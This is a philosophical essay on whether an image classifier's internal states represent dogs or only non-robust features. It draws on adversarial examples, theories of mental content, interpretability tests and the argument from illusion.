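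Training usually doesn't include altered cars, so it doesn't select against a dog state that responds to them. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about these theories and interpretability research, makes the same point about a horse detector in the brain that fires for a cow at night. If no ancestor ever met a cow at night, past selection gives little reason to call the detector broken. Adversarial training does select against responding to altered cars, because the response then raises the loss. On a theory based on selection, two networks that both respond to dogs could therefore differ in what their states are about because only one had adversarial training.

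Training also adjusts the whole network at once. Another commenter notes that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them and combined them well. Selection would then give a function to the network's answer, but not necessarily a simple one to each unit. This makes it much harder to infer the content of a single state from the training objective.

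### What correction would bring the state to track

On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on how learning will change the state, rather than on its past. The state is about whatever it tends to track more accurately as the system learns from its prediction errors. Someone who applies the concept "apple" to wax fruit and then bites into it will be surprised, and will make that mistake less often. Such corrections make the concept track apples more accurately, so it was about apples all along, even when the person couldn't tell them from wax.

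The theory explains error naturally, because the system itself can discover that it was wrong. It also favours contents such as "apple" over more cautious ones such as "looks like an apple", which would correctly describe even the wax fruit.

An ordinary classifier can't detect that the altered car isn't a dog, because it gets no feedback after it gives its answer. Its predictions were compared with labels during training, but people supplied those labels, and Buckner means his theory for whole agents that can detect their own errors. Further training on altered cars labelled "car" would probably stop the dog state from responding to at least some of them, which suggests that its content is closer to "dog" than to the faint pattern. But further training on different data could make the state respond to something else.

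Buckner's theory therefore seems to make a state's present content depend on the system's future, which is awkward. If an engineer were going to retrain one copy of a classifier and delete another, it would be strange for their present states to differ in content for that reason. Buckner can avoid this by appealing to how a system tends to learn rather than to what will actually happen to it, but it is unclear whether a classifier that no longer learns has any such tendency. A robot that drove round the car, expected legs and found wheels would fit his theory much better. He also allows for several tiers of content, including a simpler kind for systems that learn only simple associations, and a classifier's states might still have that kind.

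### Is the state only about numbers?

Frances Egan doubts that we need to look for a worldly content. Facchin sets out her deflationary view, before criticising it, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. A system computes a function if its physical states can be matched with the function's inputs and outputs. These inputs and outputs are numbers or other mathematical objects, and Egan holds that these mathematical contents are the only contents the system really represents. The retina, for example, computes a function that smooths the pattern of light. In our surroundings this helps an animal find edges, so scientists say for convenience that the retina represents edges, a description Egan calls a gloss.

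On this view, the dog state represents a list of numbers, and the classifier calculates those numbers correctly for the altered image of a car. Saying that it "mistook a car for a dog" describes how well the result serves our purposes.

Facchin objects that mathematical contents can't explain adversarial examples. Such an explanation needs a systematic connection between the numbers and the error. For example, if someone's hand overshoots a cup because the brain computed too large a movement, a larger number goes with a larger overshoot. But an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another with different weights in the same way. Since the same error occurs with different numbers, he concludes that the numbers don't explain it. He adds that adversarial examples surprised researchers who already knew what classifiers compute, and that the leading explanations involve worldly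 contents. Ilyas and colleagues appeal to features, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks can't distinguish looking like something from being it.

The objection is weaker than it seems. Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 2. Two classifiers with different weights may likewise respond similarly to a small change in their input, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer. Results from Sabour and colleagues and from Nakkiran also show that transfer is less regular than Facchin assumes. Researchers were surprised because, although they knew the form of the calculation, they hadn't worked out its consequences. Attackers work out those consequences to make adversarial examples.

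Ilyas and colleagues' explanation doesn't require states about dogs either, since their features need only correlate with labels. It does require facts about which patterns occur in photographs of dogs, but Egan's account can include these because it combines the mathematics with facts about a system's surroundings. Facchin replies that adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on different images, but two sets of ordinary photographs can contain the same patterns. The rest of his objection is that we need to mention cars and dogs to call the network's answer an error. That shows that our description refers to things in the world, which Egan can accept as part of the gloss.

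Facchin's other, more damaging argument is that mathematical contents also have a disjunction problem. Suppose a device with two inputs outputs @ if both inputs are @, and # otherwise. If @ stands for "true" and # for "false", the device computes "and". If they stand for the opposite values, it computes "or". Nothing in the device favours one reading. Similarly, a device that adds the numbers 1 to 9 could equally be calculating with American presidents, so that Jackson (the seventh) and Harrison (the ninth) give Lincoln (the sixteenth). If Egan's view is attractive because worldly contents are indeterminate, it is a problem that mathematical contents are indeterminate too.

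### Tests on a trained network

Interpretability researchers need tests they can run without waiting for philosophers to agree. Williams and colleagues point to Harding (2023), who turned ideas from theories of content into criteria for experiments on neural networks. The criteria concern information, use and misrepresentation, and they could be applied to the dog state.

- Information: a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the internal states, can tell from the state whether the photograph shows a dog.
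- Use: if a researcher removes that information from the state, the network gets worse at recognising dogs.
- Misrepresentation: if a researcher changes the state for a photograph of a car to make it indicate a dog, the later layers proceed as if there were a dog, and the network makes the corresponding mistake.

The requirement that a network use the information matters because a probe can find information that the network ignores. Levinstein and Herrmann apply the same requirement to supposed beliefs in language models. The requirement that a state be able to misrepresent lets researchers produce and measure errors. If correlation alone settled a state's content, any input that triggered the state by mistake would count as part of that content instead of as an error.

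These tests don't automatically distinguish a state that represents dogs from one that represents fur. One popular method, Iterative Null Space Projection, repeatedly finds directions from which a probe can read a property and deletes them. If dogs and fur nearly always occur together, deleting one will tend to delete the other, and performance will fall whichever one the state represents. Harding argues that the method fails to separate a proposed content from confounding ones. A better design would use photographs that show one without the other, such as hairless dogs and furry slippers. If the state responded to the slippers and not to the hairless dogs, that would be strong evidence against "dog". The result would still apply only to the candidates the researcher had thought of, and an unnoticed pattern might explain both responses.

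*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research. Suppose a direction in a network represents "horse" but sometimes becomes active for a cow at night. A researcher who relies on correlations will conclude that the direction has two meanings, when it may have one meaning and sometimes be wrong. John and Steve suggest studying what training optimised the direction for as well as what it does, though John doubts that this is the final answer.

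A commenter adds that the error may come from the measuring tool. If a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature activates for a raccoon, the network's own cat detector may have been right and the autoencoder's version of it may be biased. Later layers may also correct an earlier layer's error, so a false state at one layer doesn't show that the network as a whole is mistaken.

Another reply in the discussion rejects the appeal to optimisation and explains error as failed prediction. Suppose someone sees a shape in a dark field and the "horse" state becomes active. If the person thinks a torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, the state meant "horse or cow at night", and there was no mistake. The state was wrong if the person confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow. This account also covers distinctions that never affected natural selection, such as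 the difference between a star and a comet.

This gives a practical test for some systems. One could show a vision-language model the altered car and ask whether the object has wheels, what it would look like from behind and whether it might bark. Answers that consistently suited a dog would be good evidence that the model's states represented more than a faint texture. A plain classifier can't answer such questions. It outputs probabilities for a fixed list of labels, and nothing it does afterwards depends on whether the object has wheels.

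Appealing to predictions doesn't avoid the distality problem, however. A prediction about what a camera will record next can fail because the pixels differ from the expected ones, even if no state is about the cow that produced them. One participant in the discussion tentatively accepts this even for people, and suggests that our beliefs are only about how past and present observations bear on future ones.

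## Do shared internal states show that a classifier represents only features?

Theories of content differ on the altered car, partly because they differ on what makes a state false. The argument from shared states has five steps, and it seems to avoid that dispute because it starts from something researchers can measure.

1. An ordinary photograph of a dog and an altered photograph of a car produce the same internal state at layer k.
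2. Everything the classifier computes after layer k depends on that state alone.
3. So from layer k onwards, the classifier treats the two photographs alike.
4. So the state represents what the two photographs have in common.
5. They have certain features in common, but only one of them shows a dog.

If all five steps hold, the state represents those features and not dogs.

### From a shared state to equal treatment

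Step 1 is only approximately true of feature adversaries, whose late states are close to the dog's but not identical. The argument still works if later layers treat the two states alike, as they do when the altered car gets the label "dog". The argument could instead start from Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network, where pictures of entirely different things had exactly the same 1,000 logits. But the logits come just before the label, so this version would not cover the earlier layers, where researchers have found units that respond to snouts and dog heads.

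Step 2 is true of a plain layered network. It is false if some connections bypass layer k, because later layers then also receive an earlier state, in which the altered car still resembles a car. It is also false of a system that can look again. A robot in the dog state computes its next state from both its current state and the next camera image, which may show wheels.

Where both steps hold, the classifier does treat the photographs alike, but it may be wrong about one of them. Suppose the float in a car's fuel tank jams halfway up. The needle points to "half full" whether the tank is half full or empty, and a driver who sees only the needle drives on in both cases. The gauge still indicates the fuel level, not just the height of the float, so its reading is wrong when the tank is empty. This shows that a state's content can go beyond what all the situations that produce it have in common.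 It doesn't show that a classifier's states are about dogs, because the gauge's content comes from its designers.

### Why content isn't just what the inputs share

Step 4 infers shared content from a shared state. If a state represents exactly what all the inputs that produce it have in common, it can never misrepresent any of them, which is the disjunction problem again. Step 4 therefore assumes, without examining the case, that the dog state does not misrepresent the car.

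If all the images that produce a state help determine what it represents, the state can't be wrong about any of them. To avoid this, a defender might count only the ordinary photographs. The state could then be wrong about unusual inputs such as the altered car, but the car would no longer help determine what the state represents.

The same reasoning would show that the state doesn't represent features either. Many of Feather and colleagues' late-stage metamers look like noise, with no fur or floppy ears that people can see, yet they produce nearly the same state as a natural photograph. If an altered car shows that the dog state isn't about dogs, such a metamer should show that it isn't about fur. Repeating the argument for each proposed feature eventually leaves only one candidate for what the state represents, the property of putting this network into that state. Anyone who still holds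 that the state represents fur has to say that it is sometimes false, and then can't object when others say the same about dogs.

The collision could still be evidence for the feature view, even if it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely collisions are if the view is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the feature view a 50% chance, and thinks collisions are 95% likely if states are about features and 90% likely if they are about dogs. Finding a collision raises the probability of the feature view to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. These numbers are invented, but Sabour and colleagues could also match states closely in untrained networks, which suggests that collisions are likely whatever a network's states are about.

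### What do the two photographs have in common?

Step 5 works only if someone can identify the features without looking at the network's internal state. If "feature" means only "whatever produces this state", saying that the photographs share a feature just repeats that they share a state. The plush slipper meets this requirement because anyone can see its fur and floppy ears, but the altered car doesn't, because the main evidence for its supposed faint pattern is the network's response to it.

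Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, finds a similar circularity in claims about how networks combine features. He separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activation is a representation if it helps the network do its task. In the relational sense, a representation stands for something in the world, as a variable in a statistical model might stand for a person's height. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent things in the relational sense, because people assign meanings to them. But he argues that nobody has shown this for the individual parts of hidden layers. Researchers who describe a network as building complex features out of simple ones assume that its early layers represent simple features. Saying that the features in hidden layers are too complex for people to recognise adds another claim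 that needs support.

Duede argues that even a saliency map highlighting an eagle's beak and white head doesn't show that the network represents beaks, partly because inactive units may matter just as much to the decision. This is a fair objection to saliency maps, but it is less convincing for InceptionV1's curve units, whose mechanism Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights and then rebuilt by hand. If Duede is right about late layers, his argument counts against the feature view as much as against the view that networks represent dogs.

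Different networks may also rely on different faint patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that several equally predictive non-robust patterns can accompany a single robust one. Floppy ears might come with a dozen faint textures, for example, and two classifiers might each learn a different few. The paper proposes that robust features are more universal, meaning that different classifiers learn roughly the same ones. It reports evidence for this from testing how well ordinary classifiers could label images in which only a robust classifier's features were still useful. An image altered for one network may therefore contain little that another network responds to, which would fit the poor transfer of Sabour and colleagues' images.

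### Real pattern, noise or artefact?

Suppose the altered image of a car does contain a pattern that also occurs in photographs of dogs. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner asks what kind of pattern it might be. Sceptics had treated the patterns behind adversarial examples as noise, while Ilyas and colleagues held that many of them belong to the data itself. Buckner suggests that some are artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

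The Doppler effect is one of his examples. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn's own note doesn't change. A listener who doesn't know about the effect will wrongly conclude that the note changed, but someone who understands it can use it to work out how fast the train is moving.

The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what might happen in a network, because it comes from a calculation. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum is

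(4/π)(sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

The signal never rises above 1, but just after the jump the sum of five waves reaches about 1.18. With 125 waves the peak is still about 1.18, but 25 times closer to the jump. This overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Whether that counts as a flaw depends on the purpose. Buckner points out that the overshoot might help someone timing a heartbeat, but could cause serious mistakes if the same calculation were used to set the voltage of a pacemaker.

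A pattern can be invisible to people without being an artefact. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. Similarly, Buckner thinks networks may beat people at Go and at predicting how proteins fold because they can follow patterns too complex and spread out for people to grasp.

Step 5 is true if the altered image of a car contains a real pattern of this kind, but it gets no support if the attack exploits noise that one network memorised. Artefacts are a less obvious case. They appear only once the network has processed the image, so they belong to the internal state that does the representing and aren't features of the input. But an artefact could still help a state represent something else. Just as the change in a train horn's pitch carries information about the train's speed, an artefact of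 a network's own processing could in principle help it detect dogs.

One way to identify an artefact is to find out how it arises. Early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step size of one operation, and replacing that operation reduced the pattern. A feature that comes and goes with design choices like this one is probably an artefact.

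Buckner also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several ways, none fully trustworthy, and have more confidence in an answer that keeps coming up. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is in effect such a test. Non-robust features from networks trained with labels were of little use to other methods, and those from networks trained without labels didn't carry over either. By Buckner's standard, this suggests that the features are artefacts. Five network designs did learn from Ilyas and colleagues' altered images, which is evidence that the features are real patterns, but all five were trained with labels, so the experiment varied the design but not the kind of training.

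But disagreement is hard to interpret, because training without labels may miss a real but faint pattern. Buckner also concedes that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

### Emeralds and altered cars

Buckner connects this to a puzzle about induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits both "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green", but the two claims predict different colours afterwards. We can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman called properties like green "projectible", but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the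 preprint of Buckner's article, points out that this only names the solution. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is established in their practices.

W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped human perception to notice properties that were useful to our ancestors. Non-robust features aren't natural in this sense, because people can't see them. But Buckner notes that Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity, so on his account these features could still be useful to science.

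A classifier's training photographs leave a similar choice open, since they may fit "this state occurs for dogs" and "this state occurs for a certain faint pattern" equally well. The altered car is like the first emerald after t, because the two descriptions differ on whether the state should occur for it. Anyone who calls the classifier's response a mistake has already assumed that "dog" is the right way to continue, and calling it correct assumes the same of the pattern.

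Some features can be ruled out on other grounds. Buckner compares grue to Goh's mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one. For example, fur alone would predict the label at least as well as fur mixed with a useless pattern, so the mixture can be dropped without loss. Goh also described features that combine many weak patterns into a useful one, and Buckner thinks scientists might want to keep these. The 10,000-pixel score is an example, and there is a good case for calling it a real pattern even though a tiny change can reverse it.

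### The argument from illusion

Philosophers of perception have long debated an argument with much the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) illustrates it with a white wall that looks yellow in peculiar lighting. According to a premise called the Phenomenal Principle, if something seems yellow to us, we are aware of something that really is yellow. The wall isn't yellow, so we must be directly aware of something else. Illusions can change gradually into accurate perception, which suggests that the same account applies when we see a white wall in daylight. The conclusion is that we are never directly aware of ordinary objects.

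| | Argument from illusion | Argument from shared states |
|---|---|---|
| Problem case | A white wall looks yellow | An altered car produces the dog state |
| Disputed premise | If something seems yellow, we are aware of something yellow | The state represents something the car really has |
| Extension to ordinary cases | Accurate seeing needs the same account | A photograph of a dog produces the same state |
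| Conclusion | We are never directly aware of walls | The state is not about dogs |

Representationalists, also called intentionalists, hold that an experience represents the world as being a certain way. They reject the Phenomenal Principle because a person can represent a white wall as yellow when nothing yellow is there. One could similarly reply that the classifier's state represents a car as a dog, but this shows only that such a misrepresentation is possible. Representationalists start from the view that human experiences represent things in the world, whereas it is disputed whether a classifier's states do.

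Griffiths (2020), in *A new objection to representationalist direct realism*, doubts that neural networks can supply the content this reply needs. In his example, a face-recognition network is simplified to three units. A friend's face produces the state (1, 1, 1), an enemy's produces (3, 3, 3) and a stranger's produces (3, 2, 3). The stranger's state is at a distance of 1 from the enemy's and 3 from the friend's, so the network can treat the stranger as an enemy. But shapes that differed in number of sides, shading and size could produce states with the same distances between them. Griffiths concludes that the states carry information about relations between faces and none about the faces' properties.

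If he is right, a late state is no more about fur than about dogs. But he reaches this conclusion by leaving out how the units connect to the world. They respond to faces because of how training set their connections to the input, and both the connections and the training matter in causal and historical theories of content.

Disjunctivists deny that perceiving something and merely seeming to perceive it are experiences of the same basic kind. Many are naive realists, who hold that when we see a tree, the tree itself is part of the experience. On this view, a hallucination has no such part, so it must be a different kind of experience, even if the person can't tell the difference. Disjunctivists apply this reply mainly to hallucinations. The altered car is more like an illusion, because the photograph does show a car, while a metamer that looks like noise is closer to a hallucination.

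Howard Robinson's objection to disjunctivism starts from something like a shared internal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), the objection supposes that someone could artificially produce the brain activity that occurs when a person sees a tree. If the same immediate cause must have the same immediate effect, the person would then have the same kind of experience with no tree there. Disjunctivists reply that brain activity alone isn't enough for seeing, because the tree is also part of the experience.

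A later version of the objection raises a worry that philosophers call screening off. If seeing a tree and hallucinating one share some element, and that element fully explains what the hallucination is like, the real tree seems to add nothing to the explanation of what seeing is like. The corresponding claim about a classifier is exact. Once its state at layer k is fixed,

P(label | state, dog present) = P(label | state)

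Dogs can have a place in an account of what the state represents. They can help to explain how the classifier came to have such a state, and on a historical theory the state's content depends on how the state arose.

The comparison fails where the argument from illusion relies on conscious experience. The Phenomenal Principle is appealing because when a wall looks yellow, something yellow seems to be present to us. Step 4 has no such support unless classifiers have experiences. Disjunctivists can also question whether a hallucination really is like a perception, because the person has only introspection to go on, whereas researchers can compare a classifier's activations number by number. The conclusions also differ, because someone who accepts the argument from illusion can still say that people perceive walls indirectly, while the feature view denies that the classifier's state is about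 dogs at all.

### What would count in favour of each view?

The feature view has a good case even without the argument from shared states. Features can explain otherwise baffling mistakes, such as a classifier labelling a grey whale a great white shark after a baseball was added to the image. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks never learned to distinguish what something looks like from what it appears to be. A cloud may look like a dog without appearing to be one, but ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to separate the two. Dujmović and colleagues weakened the evidence that people and networks respond to the same likenesses, but this point about training doesn't depend on that evidence.

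The best argument for the other view is that "dog" may be a simpler description of when the state occurs than any list of features. A running greyhound, a poodle seen from behind and a puppy under a blanket have few visible features in common. If they all produce the state, a list would have to grow with each new example, whereas "dog" covers them all if we treat the slipper and the altered car as errors. Defenders of the feature view can reply that a complicated feature is still a feature, and that a large network can compute very complicated ones.

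Changes of view and lighting would help to show whether the state represents a dog or only a feature such as fur. One could film a dog as it turns and the light fades, so that its snout, ears and fur disappear one at a time, and measure how active the state's direction remains. If the direction stayed active as each feature disappeared, but was not active for a furry slipper, none of those features alone could explain its activity. If its activity fell whenever shade hid the texture of the fur, the direction would more likely represent fur. The film should include angles missing from the training photographs, because the classifier could have learned separate features for each familiar view.

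A system with memory allows a stricter test. If the state persists when the dog walks behind a wall, it is about something that is not in the current picture, like the cars' record of removed traffic signs. It might still be about a feature of an earlier picture.

Later evidence could separate the two views more clearly. Suppose a system that can process further images assigns a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, to the altered photograph showing a dog rather than a car. A second photograph then shows the same object from the side, with wheels, which is 100 times as likely if the object is a car. The odds of a dog fall to 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 16%. The wheels are a reason to revise the system's state if that state was about a dog, but not if it was about a faint pattern in the original photograph, because they have no bearing on whether the pattern was there.

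The correction might occur in a later state and leave the original one unchanged. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to people who know they are equal, but this doesn't show that vision fails to represent length. So if a dog state persisted after the system had seen the wheels, but a later state had replaced "dog" with "car", the persistence would be weak evidence for the feature view. We can't run this test on an ordinary image classifier, because it labels each picture separately.
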